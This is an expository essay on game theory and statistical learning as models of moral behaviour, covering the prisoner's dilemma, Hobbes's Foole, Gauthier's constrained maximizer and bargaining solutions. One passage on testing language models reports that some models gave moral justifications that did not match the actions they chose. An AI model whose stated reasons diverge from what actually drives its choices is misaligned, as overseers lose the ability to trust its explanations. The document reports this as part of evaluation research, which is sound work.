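# Game theory and statistical learning as models of moral behaviour and ethical reasoning

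## Games, learning from examples, and what a moral model describes

Moral philosophers have mostly worked with arguments and imagined cases. Since the middle of the twentieth century, some of them, along with economists, biologists, psychologists and computer scientists, have also built mathematical models of morality. Most of the mathematics comes from game theory and statistical learning theory. Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, such as whether to keep a promise when the other party may break theirs. Statistical learning theory is the study of how reliably a rule for new cases can be learned from known examples. In ethics, the examples are acts that someone has already judged.

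A game theorist starts from people's preferences and works out what they will do. Someone using statistical learning starts from moral verdicts and looks for a rule that reproduces them. Neither method includes a moral standard, so any moral content in the result comes from the preferences or verdicts the modeller supplied.

### Two soldiers at a mountain pass

A game has players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff for each player at every combination of strategies. A strategy is a complete plan of action, which in the simplest games is a single act. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is by the player's own preferences.

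Moral philosophy's standard example comes from Edna Ullmann-Margalit's *The Emergence of Norms* (1977), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) retells it with numerical payoffs. Two soldiers man mortars at a mountain pass as the enemy advances. Each must stay or flee without seeing what the other does. If both stay, they halt the advance but will almost surely be injured. If both flee, the enemy takes the pass and captures them. If only one stays, he dies holding off the enemy and the other escapes unharmed. The first number in each cell is soldier 1's payoff, and the second is soldier 2's.

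| | Soldier 2 stays | Soldier 2 flees |
|---|---|---|
| **Soldier 1 stays** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Soldier 1 flees** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If soldier 2 stays, soldier 1 gets 3 by fleeing and 2 by staying. If soldier 2 flees, soldier 1 gets 1 by fleeing and 0 by staying. Fleeing is better either way, and game theorists call such a strategy strictly dominant. Soldier 2 faces the same payoffs and reaches the same conclusion, so both flee and are captured, with a payoff of 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by staying.

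A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. We can find the equilibria of this game by checking all four cells. If both soldiers stay, either would gain by fleeing (3 instead of 2). If one stays and the other flees, the one who stayed would do better to flee too (1 instead of 0). If both flee, neither gains by switching, because a soldier who stayed alone would get 0 instead of 1. Mutual flight is therefore the only equilibrium, even though both soldiers prefer mutual resistance.

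This is the prisoner's dilemma, which takes its name from a story about two arrested robbers who must each decide whether to confess. To stay is to cooperate; to flee is to defect. For the argument just given only the order of the four payoffs matters, and any other numbers in the same order would lead to the same place. (Their sizes begin to matter once a model averages payoffs over many encounters.)

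Swearing to stay would not be enough by itself to help the soldiers. A soldier who trusts the oath can get a payoff of 3 by breaking it, and one who distrusts it does better to run. Ullmann-Margalit suggested that moral norms can solve this problem, because people who are committed to keeping promises, and to punishing those who don't, have in effect chained themselves to their mortars. She thought situations like the soldiers' were common. *Where Do Norms Come From?*, a review of her book in The New Rambler, lists paying income tax, voting and not cutting across a neighbour's lawn among the examples. They belong to a wider family called social dilemmas, in which individual incentives lead to a result worse for everyone than cooperation.

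A solution concept is a rule for deciding which outcomes of a game count as its solution. The most widely used one, Nash equilibrium, often picks out several. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives a game in which two players get 10 each if both choose the first option, 1 each if both choose the second, and nothing if their choices differ. Both ways of matching are equilibria, including the plainly worse one, because a player who switches alone gets nothing. Much moral modelling is about how people come to settle on one equilibrium rather than another.

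The payoffs don't imply that the soldiers are selfish, though readers new to the subject tend to think so. A soldier who would rather die than desert a comrade has different payoffs and so is in a different game. *Ethics, Morality, and Game Theory* (Alfano, Rusch and Uhl, 2018) recounts a dispute over this. Robert Solomon called game theory a disaster in ethics and its "rational" agent a monster. Ken Binmore, a game theorist, replied that the theory concerns only consistent choice and fits altruists as well as egoists. Alfano, Rusch and Uhl side with Binmore, and he is surely right about the mathematics. But if payoffs can include any motive, no behaviour could count against the theory, and a model predicts something only once someone has found out, independently of the choice in question, what the players want.

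### Promises, lies and a table of verdicts

Suppose someone has no theory of what people want and no moral principle, only a handful of acts and people's verdicts on them. To learn from these, they first describe each act by a few recorded properties, called features, and attach the verdict, called a label. They then derive a rule from these examples, called training cases, and test it on new cases. The table below is a toy example with invented verdicts.

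| Case | Promise broken? | Lie told? | Serious harm prevented? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Training cases* | | | | |
| Ann skips a promised lunch to watch television | yes | no | no | wrong |
| A dealer lies about a car's brakes | no | yes | no | wrong |
| Ben returns a book on the day he promised | no | no | no | not wrong |
| Carla misses a promised lunch to drive an injured stranger to hospital | yes | no | yes | not wrong |
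| Dan does not repay a loan as promised, and lies about why | yes | yes | no | wrong |
| *New cases* | | | | |
| Eva lies to a gunman about where his victim is hiding | no | yes | yes | not wrong |
| Finn breaks a promise to help a friend move, and sleeps in | yes | no | no | wrong |
| Gita lies to a friend to keep a surprise party secret | no | yes | no | not wrong |

A learner might try these three rules. Under the strict rule, every broken promise and every lie is wrong. Under the emergency rule, each is wrong unless it prevents serious harm. Under the no-lies rule, breaking a promise is excusable in an emergency, but lying never is.

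| Rule | Mistakes on the 5 training cases | Mistakes on the 3 new cases |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1 | 2 |
| Emergency | 0 | 1 |
| No-lies | 0 | 2 |

The strict rule fails on Carla's trip to the hospital. The emergency rule and the no-lies rule both fit the training cases perfectly and give different answers only when Eva meets the gunman. The learner therefore had no basis in the first five rows for preferring either one, and other rules fit those rows too. Three yes-or-no features make eight possible kinds of case. A rule may call each kind wrong or not wrong, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules. The training cases cover five of the eight kinds and leave three open, so 2³ = 8 different rules fit all the training cases.

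Harman and Kulkarni (2009), in *Precis of "Reliable Reasoning"*, state the general lesson. If a learner may choose from every conceivable rule, then a perfect fit to the data is compatible with any verdict whatever on new kinds of case, so the set of candidate rules has to have limits. They also give the setting its mathematical form. Each case is a point in a space with one dimension for every feature, and an unknown probability distribution governs which cases turn up and which labels go with them. Write x for the features of a case, y for its label and h for a rule. The rule's training error is the share of training cases on which h(x) differs from y, which anyone can count. Its generalisation error is the probability that h(x) ≠ y on a fresh case from the same source. That is the number one really wants, and one can only estimate it. (Three new cases are far too few for an estimate; with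 three hundred one could begin to trust it.)

Gita's party shows a different kind of failure. Her lie has the same features as the car dealer's, yet people gave the two opposite labels. No rule that uses only these three columns can label both correctly, however much data the learner collects. Somebody has to think of a better column, perhaps whether the deceived person would mind on finding out.

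Any model of this kind has two limitations. The simplest guarantees of learning theory assume that new cases come from the same source as the old ones, so a rule that does well on lunches and used cars may do badly on cases from a war. The second limitation is that "error" here means disagreement with the people who labelled the examples. If they were all wrong about surprise parties, a rule with no error would be wrong too.

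### Behaviour, judgement and reasoning

A soldier may run and believe that running was wrong, without having arrived at either the action or the belief by using the payoff table. Moral behaviour is what an agent does, moral judgement is the verdict it gives, and moral reasoning is how it gets from considerations to a verdict. Ordinary usage is looser, and the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2011) notes that "moral judgement" can mean the activity of thinking about whether something has a moral attribute, the resulting state of mind, or the content of that state. Separating the activity from its result is useful for modelling, because evidence about one is often poor evidence about the other.

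People's moral judgments can easily differ from what they do. In the best-known dilemmas in moral psychology, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. Most people approve of turning a switch so that it kills one worker instead, but most disapprove of pushing a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. According to *Virtual Morality*, it is still unclear how these written answers relate to what the same people would do on the bridge. Both that study and *What we say and what we do* start from the fact that people fail to practise what they preach. Alfano and his co-authors take this as a reason to prefer games to surveys, because people don't fully know their own motives and a choice with something at stake may reveal more than a questionnaire. That seems fair for studying behaviour. But for someone who wants to know what people think is right, a player who cheats and feels bad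 about it is just as misleading as a survey respondent who flatters himself.

What people do is also weak evidence of how they reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes strategic behaviour from strategic reasoning and notes that natural, cultural or market selection can produce behaviour that fits a game-theoretic model without anyone deliberating. Some theorists want a theory that applies to bees as well as people. If selection can produce such behaviour, a model that fits what people do does not show how they reasoned, or whether they reasoned at all.

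The gap between verdict and reasoning now matters in practice because large language models, the systems behind chatbots, produce verdicts and justifications with equal fluency. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) criticise existing tests for mostly checking whether a model predicts the right verdict. They break reasoning into parts that can be scored separately: identifying the morally relevant features of a situation, weighing them, stating the reasons those features give, combining them into a judgement, and noticing when needed information is missing. Whoever draws up a toy table like the one above does the first part in advance, by choosing columns for what might matter. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) studied 13 language models and found that nearly all used the language of the highest stages of moral development whatever the dilemma, and that some gave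 justifications that did not match the actions they chose.

### Predicting, explaining, justifying

People may also want a model to predict acts or verdicts, to explain why they occur, or to justify them by giving reasons for thinking them right. These aims are easy to confuse because "morality" has both a descriptive and a normative sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* distinguishes the codes that a society or a person accepts from the code that all rational people would put forward under specified conditions.

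An example from Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017), in *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, shows how these aims can conflict. The wording of a dilemma can change people's answers even when the facts stay the same, which psychologists call framing. Suppose 100 people judge the same act under two descriptions, and 70 approve when the description mentions the lives saved but only 40 approve when it mentions the lives lost. A model that answers "approve" to the first description and "disapprove" to the second matches 70 + 60 = 130 of the 200 answers. A model that gives the same verdict both times can match at most 70 + 40 = 110, by always approving. The first model predicts better even though it contradicts itself. Conitzer and his co-authors conclude that a system meant to mirror human judgement has to copy framing effects, while one meant to judge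 coherently may have to avoid them. The first model's accuracy doesn't explain people's judgements either, since the model might contain only a record of which words go with which answers.

Explanation and justification are just as easy to confuse. If Ullmann-Margalit is right, the prisoner's dilemma helps to explain why armies have norms against desertion. But the explanation applies equally to an army that is in the wrong, whose soldiers should perhaps desert.

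### From Hobbes to machine learning

Scholars now read several early modern philosophers as forerunners of game theory. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people without a government would fall into war even if none of them were wicked, because each has reason to strike first once he suspects that the other might. He proposed a ruler who punishes promise-breakers, which gives people a reason to keep their word. David Hume, in *Of the Obligation of Promises*, a section of his *Treatise* (1740), describes two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Neither cares for the other or trusts him to return a day's work, so they don't help each other and both lose their harvests. Hume's solution is the convention of promising, under which anyone who breaks their word is never trusted again. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern supplied the mathematics in their 1944 treatise. Ten years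 later, Richard Braithwaite used his inaugural lecture at Cambridge to apply it to a moral problem, how two musicians in adjoining flats should share out the time for playing. The philosopher Patrick Suppes, in his *Review of Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (1958), defended the project warmly, though he reported that a colleague of the Oxford school had laughed at "such absurd computations". Braithwaite had hoped that game theory might change moral philosophy as statistics had changed the social sciences, but this has not happened. Learning theory came to ethics much later, when the philosopher Gilbert Harman and the engineer Sanjeev Kulkarni introduced it to philosophers in a 2007 book. Harman used it to defend moral judgements that rest on no general principle. In 2017 Conitzer and his co-authors, a group of philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists at Duke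 University, proposed using game theory and learning theory together.

### What each kind of work can establish

Checking the four cells above proves that two players with those payoffs will both flee if each picks the best reply to the other. Other proofs in this field can be far more general. Some theorems of learning theory, for example, hold for every probability distribution. But whether any actual soldier has those payoffs is a question of fact that mathematics cannot answer.

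Researchers use simulations when the mathematics is too complicated, or when they are interested in a process rather than its end point. They program a population of simple agents, let the more successful strategies spread, and record where the population ends up from many different starting points. A simulation can show that a proposed mechanism is enough to produce equal sharing, for example, and how often it does so, but not that humans came to share that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also warns that explaining why a trait such as fair division would evolve does not show that it is rational to be fair.

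Establishing facts about people requires studying them. In an experiment, the researcher controls the money at stake and what each player knows, and can therefore refute a specific claim about motives, such as the claim that players care only about their own earnings. Cooperation in a laboratory game whose cash payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma can refute that claim, but Alfano and colleagues argue that it does not refute the prisoner's dilemma itself. The players evidently care about something besides the money, so by their own preferences they were playing a different game.

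When a trained system predicts verdicts on new cases, the features or text it works from must contain enough information to predict them, whether or not human judges use the same cues. Whether the system is any good at morality is more contentious. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) distinguishes moral performance, which is acceptable output, from moral competence, which is the capacity to produce such output for the right reasons. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, a paper in *Nature* by researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities argues that current tests do not establish competence. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. When leading models wrote their own marking schemes for moral analyses, they captured 83 to 89 per cent of the considerations in schemes written by people. That is better evidence than a score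 for matching verdicts, because it concerns the considerations themselves. But a model can list the right considerations and still reach its verdict in some other way. To find that out, a tester would have to change one consideration at a time and see whether the verdict changes.

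## Proofs about rational players, agreements and fair division

The two soldiers choose at the same moment, but people who exchange promises usually act in turn, and whoever goes second already has what she wanted. Suppose Claudia promised to help Laura today, Laura promised to help Claudia tomorrow, and Claudia has kept her word. If Laura keeps hers, each gets a payoff of 2. If Laura breaks it, she gets 3 and Claudia gets 0. Why should Laura keep her promise?

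In chapter 15 of *Leviathan* (*Of Other Laws of Nature* in the Standard Ebooks edition), Hobbes has a character called the Foole raise this question. The Foole accepts that people make covenants and that breaking one is called injustice, but he doubts that injustice is always against reason, since he thinks reason requires each of us to pursue our own good. His most extreme case is an heir who murders his father for the crown.

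The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Claudia may reject the Foole's reasoning herself and still suspect, before Laura has done anything, that Laura accepts it. Claudia then expects a payoff of 0 if she helps first and 1 if she doesn't, so she doesn't help. Laura doesn't help either, and both end up with 1.

Hobbes replied that nobody can survive without allies. If a man thinks it reasonable to deceive the people who help him, they will keep him among them only by mistake, and he can't count on that. If he gets away with it, he was lucky, and his choice was still unreasonable. Hobbes also argued that a rebel can't reasonably expect to seize a throne, and that if he succeeds, he teaches others to try the same against him.

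This reply depends on what happens afterwards. It gives Laura no reason to help if she will never need anyone again. (Guilt would give her one, if it cost her more than 1 and so brought her 3 below 2, but the Foole was asking about people who feel no such thing.)

### Promises among people who will meet again

Suppose Claudia and Laura play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Let δ be the weight a player gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. It can stand for patience or the chance that there will be a next round. Laura uses permanent retaliation, which means she cooperates until Claudia defects and always defects after that.

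If Claudia always cooperates, she gets 2 in every round, which is worth

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).

If she defects now, she gets 3 once. From then on Laura defects, Claudia can do no better than defect too, and she gets 1 a round. That is worth

3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good as cheating when 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. Dividing the one-off gain from cheating, 3 − 2, by the drop from the cheating payoff to the punishment payoff, 3 − 1, gives the same threshold. If δ is 0.8, cooperation is worth 10 and cheating is worth 7.

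If δ is the chance of another round, a value of 1/2 means that the two meet twice on average, which is a modest requirement. But they must not know which round is the last. If they did, they would be in the soldiers' position in that round and both would defect. Nothing they did in the round before could change that, so they would defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

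Most of us deal with many people, not one permanent partner. The economist Robert Sugden proposed a rule for this situation in 1986: cooperate with a partner who is innocent, and defect against one who is guilty. A person becomes guilty by defecting against an innocent partner. Defecting against a guilty partner leaves one's own innocence intact, since otherwise everyone who punished a cheat would become a target in turn. If everyone else follows the rule, Claudia faces the same comparison as before, 2 in every round against 3 once and 1 thereafter, and the threshold is again 1/2. (To get that 1 she has to abandon the rule once she is guilty. If she kept to it, she would go on cooperating with innocent people who defect against her, and get 0.)

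Sugden's rule works only if people know who is guilty. If a broken promise is discovered with probability d, and the cheat is otherwise still thought innocent, the threshold for δ rises from 1/2 to 1/(1 + d). So δ must be at least 2/3 if half of all cheating is discovered, and about 0.91 if only a tenth is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that telling who is guilty is likely to get harder as a community grows. This weakens Hobbes's claim that a cheat can't rely on other people's mistakes, because in a large city he can estimate rather well how often they make them. Hobbes could answer that an outcast in the state of nature dies, which is far worse than a payoff of 1, so even a small risk of discovery might deter a cheat. That answer is less convincing for a modern city, where an exposed cheat can usually move away.

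A deeper difficulty comes from the folk theorem, so called because it was widely known among game theorists before anyone published it. Roughly, if players care enough about the future, any feasible pattern of play that gives each of them more on average than they could secure alone is the outcome of some equilibrium. Permanent retaliation and Sugden's rule are examples. In this game a player can always secure 1 by defecting.

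Many of these equilibria are unattractive. Suppose Claudia and Laura both cooperate for two rounds, and in every third round Claudia cooperates while Laura defects. Claudia averages 4/3 a round and Laura 7/3. If either departs from the pattern, both defect forever. When δ is 0.9, Claudia does better to follow the pattern, because departing from it would leave her with 1 a round. Permanent defection by everyone is also an equilibrium. The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson similarly concluded that if enough people are willing to punish those who break a norm, almost any norm can become stable, including a cruel one.

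So repeated play gives the Foole a reason to keep his promises if he lives among people who reward promise-keeping. In a society at a different equilibrium, it may give him a reason to join in the exploitation.

### Gauthier's constrained maximizer

None of this helps the soldiers at the pass, who may never meet again. The philosopher David Gauthier wanted an answer that would hold even for a single encounter. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he asked which kind of person does best, rather than which act does best. A straightforward maximizer always does whatever best serves her own preferences at the time. A constrained maximizer does her part in a fair and mutually beneficial arrangement if she expects the others to do theirs. Otherwise, she behaves like a straightforward maximizer.

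If everyone could see everyone else's disposition, two constrained maximizers would cooperate and get 2 each, and every other pair would defect and get 1 each. So a constrained maximizer would never do worse than a straightforward one and would sometimes do better.

But people can't judge each other's dispositions perfectly. Gauthier called them translucent, meaning neither transparent nor opaque. Let p be the chance that two constrained maximizers recognise each other and cooperate. Let q be the chance that a constrained maximizer mistakes a straightforward maximizer for a constrained one while he recognises her, so that he exploits her. Let r be the share of constrained maximizers in the population. In all other encounters both players defect and get 1.

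A constrained maximizer therefore starts from 1. With probability rp she meets and recognises another of her kind, and gains 1. With probability (1 − r)q she is exploited, and loses 1. A straightforward maximizer also starts from 1, and with probability rq he exploits someone and gains 2. Their expected payoffs are

constrained: 1 + rp − (1 − r)q

straightforward: 1 + 2rq.

The constrained maximizer does better when rp − (1 − r)q > 2rq, which simplifies to

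p/q > (1 + r)/r.

When half the population is constrained, the right-hand side is 3, so successful recognition must be more than three times as likely as exploitation. If p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, constrained maximizers expect a payoff of 1.3 and straightforward ones 1.2. If p falls to 0.6 and q rises to 0.3, the payoffs are 1.15 and 1.3, so straightforward maximizers do better.

The requirement is also harder to meet when constrained maximizers are rare. If they make up a tenth of the population, p has to be more than 11 times q, and even when nearly everyone is a constrained maximizer, p has to be about twice q. A society of straightforward maximizers would therefore tend to stay as it is, because the first few people to become constrained maximizers would mostly meet people who take advantage of them.

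Franssen's *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (1994) refined the calculation to allow for accidental exploitation, then raised a more basic objection. The argument seems to work only for one person entering a population of people who follow fixed rules and make no strategic choices. The formula takes r as given, but if everyone chooses a disposition at the same time, r depends on all their choices, so nobody can know it before deciding.

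Other critics doubt that people can recognise a constrained maximizer at all. Gauthier replied that constrained maximizers have a strong reason to become good at it, because they can't gain from their disposition otherwise. That is true, but cheats have just as strong a reason to become good at looking honest.

### Why keep to it at the moment of action?

Suppose players can recognize each other's dispositions perfectly. Claudia sees that Laura is a constrained maximizer and helps her first. Laura now has nothing more to gain from her disposition, and she would get 3 by dropping it and 2 by keeping it. If she adopted it because it benefited her, why should she keep it once it no longer does?

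Jean Hampton made a similar objection to Hobbes. She argued that if rational self-interest stops people from cooperating before they make an agreement, it should also stop them from keeping the agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* applies this objection to Gauthier.

Gauthier answered that an act can be rational because it comes from a disposition that was rational to acquire, even if another act would have been better for the agent. In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh (1989) argued that this answer depends on what a disposition is, and that Gauthier had described dispositions in two incompatible ways.

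It might be a permanent mechanism, like a strong habit or a compulsion induced by hypnosis, which makes Laura cooperate whatever she wants at the time. This gives Claudia good reason to trust Laura, and Laura good reason to acquire the mechanism. But when Laura cooperates because of it, she isn't acting rationally by Gauthier's definition, which requires her to satisfy her present preferences. On this reading, MacIntosh says, she has "rationally causally configured" herself to behave irrationally.

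Alternatively, Laura may have acquired a new preference for cooperating with people who share that preference. Her cooperation is then rational and voluntary, but she is no longer constraining herself, because she is doing what she most wants. MacIntosh thinks this interpretation fits most of what Gauthier says. If it is right, Laura's new preferences mean she is no longer in a prisoner's dilemma, and Gauthier has shown why a rational person might want to change her preferences rather than why Laura should keep her promise if she still had her old ones.

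Ken Binmore objected more bluntly that rational cooperation in a one-off prisoner's dilemma contradicts the logic of game theory. If payoffs record what players would choose, a player who cooperates shows that the payoffs were wrong. Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, defends Gauthier against this objection by taking payoffs to represent a person's preferences in decisions that involve no other rational agent. This definition leaves open how a rational person should choose when another is choosing too, so Gauthier's proposal is at least coherent.

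Sugden also offers a more sympathetic reading of the theory, using an example from football. A player is about to pass to a teammate, and they have no time to talk. If both go left, they have a 10 per cent chance of scoring. If both go right, the chance is 11 per cent, and if they go different ways, it is zero. They should both go right, but going left together and going right together are both equilibria, and a player reasoning alone can't choose between them. Their coach can choose by answering the question "What should we do?" Sugden suggests that a constrained maximizer asks this question too, and acts on a joint strategy because the players would have agreed on it.

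This seems the best defence of Gauthier, but the football case is easier than the one he needs to solve. A footballer who expects his teammate to go right has no reason to go left, whereas Laura does have a reason to break her promise once she expects Claudia to keep hers. She will want to know why the answer to "What should we do?" should outweigh that reason.

### Dividing the gains from an agreement

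A constrained maximizer also needs to know which arrangements are fair, because she won't cooperate on just any terms. Gauthier, like Braithwaite before him, looked for the answer in bargaining theory. In 1950 John Nash had described a bargaining problem by the pairs of payoffs that two people could reach by agreement and the pair they would get if they failed to agree, called the disagreement point.

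Suppose Nora and Tom can rent a workshop for 12 hours a week. An hour is worth 1 to whoever uses it, but Tom has only enough work for 6 hours. If they can't agree on how to share the time, they lose the workshop and both get 0.

Nash's solution maximises the product of the two people's gains over the disagreement point. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky's solution instead gives each person the same fraction of the most they could have gained. Nora could have gained at most 12, and Tom at most 6.

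| | Nora's hours | Tom's hours | Product of gains | Nora's fraction of her maximum | Tom's fraction of his maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nash** | 6 | 6 | 36 | 1/2 | 1 |
| **Kalai–Smorodinsky** | 8 | 4 | 32 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Gauthier's 1986 theory gives the same answer as Kalai and Smorodinsky's whenever there are two people. He defined each bargainer's relative concession as the share of their greatest possible gain that they give up, and chose the agreement that makes the largest relative concession as small as possible. At 6 hours each, Nora gives up half of her possible gain and Tom gives up nothing. If Nora gets 8 hours and Tom gets 4, each gives up a third, and any other division would make one of them give up more.

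Is it fair for Tom to have fewer hours because he has less use for them? The two solutions give different answers because they rest on different axioms, the general conditions that a solution must satisfy. Nash proved that his is the only one that meets four:

- No other outcome is better for one person without being worse for the other.
- People in identical positions get identical payoffs.
- The units in which each person's payoffs are measured make no difference.
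- Removing options that nobody would have chosen makes no difference.

The last condition is the controversial one. If Tom found enough work for 12 hours, Nash's solution would still give each person 6 hours, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would raise his share from 4 hours to 6. Tom's limited need for the workshop doesn't affect his share under Nash's solution as long as he can use 6 hours.

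But Nash's solution can also penalise someone for having better opportunities. Suppose the best available outcomes for two people lie on straight lines from (0, 100) to (75, 75) and from there to (100, 0), and each gets 0 if they disagree. Nash's solution gives them 75 each. Now suppose new opportunities let the second person get more for almost every payoff the first might have, so that the best outcomes lie on a line from (0, 100) to (100, 70). Nash's solution is now (100, 70), so the second person gets 5 less even though the changes were all in her favour. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution rises from 75 to about 77 for each of them.

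The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that no single solution is clearly best, since each lacks some property that looks reasonable. The proofs clarify the choice because anyone who prefers one solution has to say which property they are willing to lose, which is as much a moral judgement as a mathematical one.

### Luke, Matthew and the disagreement point

Braithwaite called his two musicians Luke and Matthew. The table below gives their payoffs for one evening, multiplied by 18 to remove the fractions. Luke's payoff comes first.

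| | Matthew is silent | Matthew plays |
|---|---|---|
| **Luke is silent** | 3, 0 | 9, 18 |
| **Luke plays** | 18, 4 | 0, 2 |

Luke and Matthew each most want to play while the other is silent. Luke's worst outcome is both playing at once, and Matthew's is neither playing. Braithwaite assumed that both would play if they failed to agree, so the disagreement point is (0, 2).

Suppose they agree to take turns, and Luke gets a share x of the evenings. Luke's average payoff is 9 + 9x and Matthew's is 18 − 14x. Nash's solution maximises the product of their gains, (9 + 9x)(16 − 14x), which gives x = 1/14. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution sets (9 + 9x)/18 equal to (16 − 14x)/16, which gives x = 4/11. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics* prints the shares as 4/14 and 7/14, which don't add up to 1; the denominators should be 11.) Braithwaite favoured a third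 solution, which makes the two men's gains proportional to some independent standard of fairness. If a unit of payoff counts equally for both, that solution gives Luke 7/23 of the evenings.

Luke gets less than half under all three, because a breakdown in talks would hurt him more. Now suppose the building has a rule that nobody may play unless both neighbours agree. The musicians' preferences stay the same, but failed talks now lead to silence, so the disagreement point is (3, 0).

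| If they fail to agree | Luke's evenings in 30 (Nash) | Luke's evenings in 30 (Kalai–Smorodinsky) |
|---|---|---|
| Both play | about 2 | about 11 |
| Both stay silent | about 9 | about 13 |

Under Nash's solution, adding a house rule gives Luke four times as many evenings, even though the rule never has to be enforced. Matthew's advantage in the original case also depends on a threat to play while Luke is playing. He would rather not carry it out, because he prefers staying silent to joining in by 4 to 2.

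John Rawls objected to outcomes like this as distribution "to each according to his threat advantage". Gauthier shared the worry and restricted the starting point of the bargain. Under his version of the Lockean proviso, nobody may bring to the bargaining table an advantage gained by making others worse off. This is hard to apply to Luke and Matthew. If Matthew plays while Luke is at the piano, each makes the other worse off than he would be playing alone. Someone must first decide what each neighbour was entitled to, and that can't be derived from the bargaining theory.

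This is a general problem for Gauthier. If the starting point is unrestricted, the strong can turn their power into a supposedly fair agreement, but if a moral rule restricts it, the agreement no longer explains where all of morality comes from. Gauthier regarded his proviso as a requirement of rational cooperation because people won't willingly keep an agreement that others forced on them. They may not keep it willingly, but people do keep unfair agreements when the alternative is worse, as Claudia did when Laura cheated her every third round.

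In 2013 Gauthier stopped treating the problem as bargaining. He described rational people as cooperators who look for outcomes that leave no possible benefit unused, and choose the one that makes the smallest proportionate gain as large as possible. For two people with the same starting point, this gives the same division as before. But it builds more cooperation into the definition of rationality, so it is less likely to persuade the Foole.

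### Binmore's self-enforcing contract

Binmore thought Gauthier had taken on an impossible task. In *Game Theory and the Social Contract* (two volumes, 1994 and 1998), Binmore rejected the idea that rational people could bind themselves to act against their own preferences. He argued that a workable social contract has to be an equilibrium of the repeated game people are already playing, so that each person does best by keeping to it as long as the others do.

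Binmore's theory starts from the folk theorem, which was a problem for the reply to the Foole. Since a society has many possible equilibria, its members need a way to settle on one without fighting over it. Binmore thinks norms of fairness evolved to do this. When people ask what is fair, they imagine agreeing on an arrangement without knowing which position in it they will occupy. Rawls had used the same device, but Binmore explains it as a product of biological and cultural evolution. He thinks culture also determines how people compare one person's gains with another's.

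Binmore argues that people reasoning in this way will arrive at the proportional solution, the kind Braithwaite favoured, because no outside power enforces the contract. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he showed that this solution is equivalent to Aristotle's principle of distributive justice. But the comparisons it depends on can change over time. Binmore thought that in the long run they would adjust until a "fair" division matched the one people would have reached by open bargaining, which is Nash's solution.

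This deals with the problem of compliance better than Gauthier's theory does, since nobody has to act against their own interests. But what people consider fair comes to depend on who has power. For example, Matthew's neighbours might come to think it fair that Luke plays on two evenings in 30.

### Whether prudence makes an act right

Together these proofs establish conditions under which keeping promises and sharing fairly are compatible with self-interest. These conditions also show when the Foole is right. If δ is 0.4 and Laura's only reason to keep her promise is the prospect of permanent retaliation, she does better by breaking it.

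The theories have particular trouble with people who can neither benefit nor threaten others. If including someone in an agreement adds nothing to what the rest can achieve, self-interested bargainers have no reason to include them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses this objection as it applies to severely disabled people and animals. One reply is that healthy people would agree to insure themselves against disability. But people who know they are healthy have little reason to pay the same premiums as those who are not, unless they already care about fairness.

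Nicholas Southwood raises an objection that would apply even if everyone could contribute. If moral rules are binding because following them serves our interests, someone who breaks one should feel annoyed at her own foolishness, but it is hard to see why she should feel guilty. Gauthier's book describes people who come to value fair cooperation for itself after living in a society that practises it. This may well explain how people come to care about morality, but Southwood's objection is about what makes an act wrong.

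Laura owes Claudia a day's work because she promised it and Claudia relied on the promise. If δ falls from 0.51 to 0.49, perhaps because Laura is thinking of moving away, her self-interested reason to help disappears, but she still owes Claudia the day's work.

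## Adding moral reasons to a game's payoffs or solution

The games so far leave out Laura's debt to Claudia, because their payoffs count only what each woman gains from the exchange. A modeller can include the debt by changing the payoffs, so that Laura minds breaking her word, or by changing the solution concept, so that the rule for solving the game takes account of promises and trust. Economists use the term "material payoff" for what a player gets in money, goods or time before any moral motive is counted. From here on, the 2, 1, 3 and 0 of the standard dilemma are material payoffs.

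### The trust game

Conitzer and colleagues begin with an experiment called the trust game. Player 1 has $100 and may give any part of it back to the experimenter, who triples it and passes it to player 2. Player 2 may then return any share to player 1. In their example, player 1 gives up $50, and player 2 receives $150 and returns $75. Player 1 ends with $125 and player 2 with $75.

Game theorists solve a game like this by backward induction, working from the last decision to the first. If player 2 cares only about his own money, he keeps everything he receives. Player 1 foresees this and sends nothing, which leaves her with $100 and him with nothing, though both would have preferred the other result. When real people play, player 1 generally does send money, and player 2 returns some.

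The players may care about each other. Conitzer and his co-authors accept that payoffs can include altruism, but they think it misses what is wrong with keeping the money. Player 1 might have $50 and player 2 $150 because she trusted him with half of her money, or because the experimenter assigned those sums by lot. If player 2 cares only about how much each of them ends up with, he has to treat the two situations alike. Yet keeping everything betrays her in the first situation, while in the second it is only declining to make a gift.

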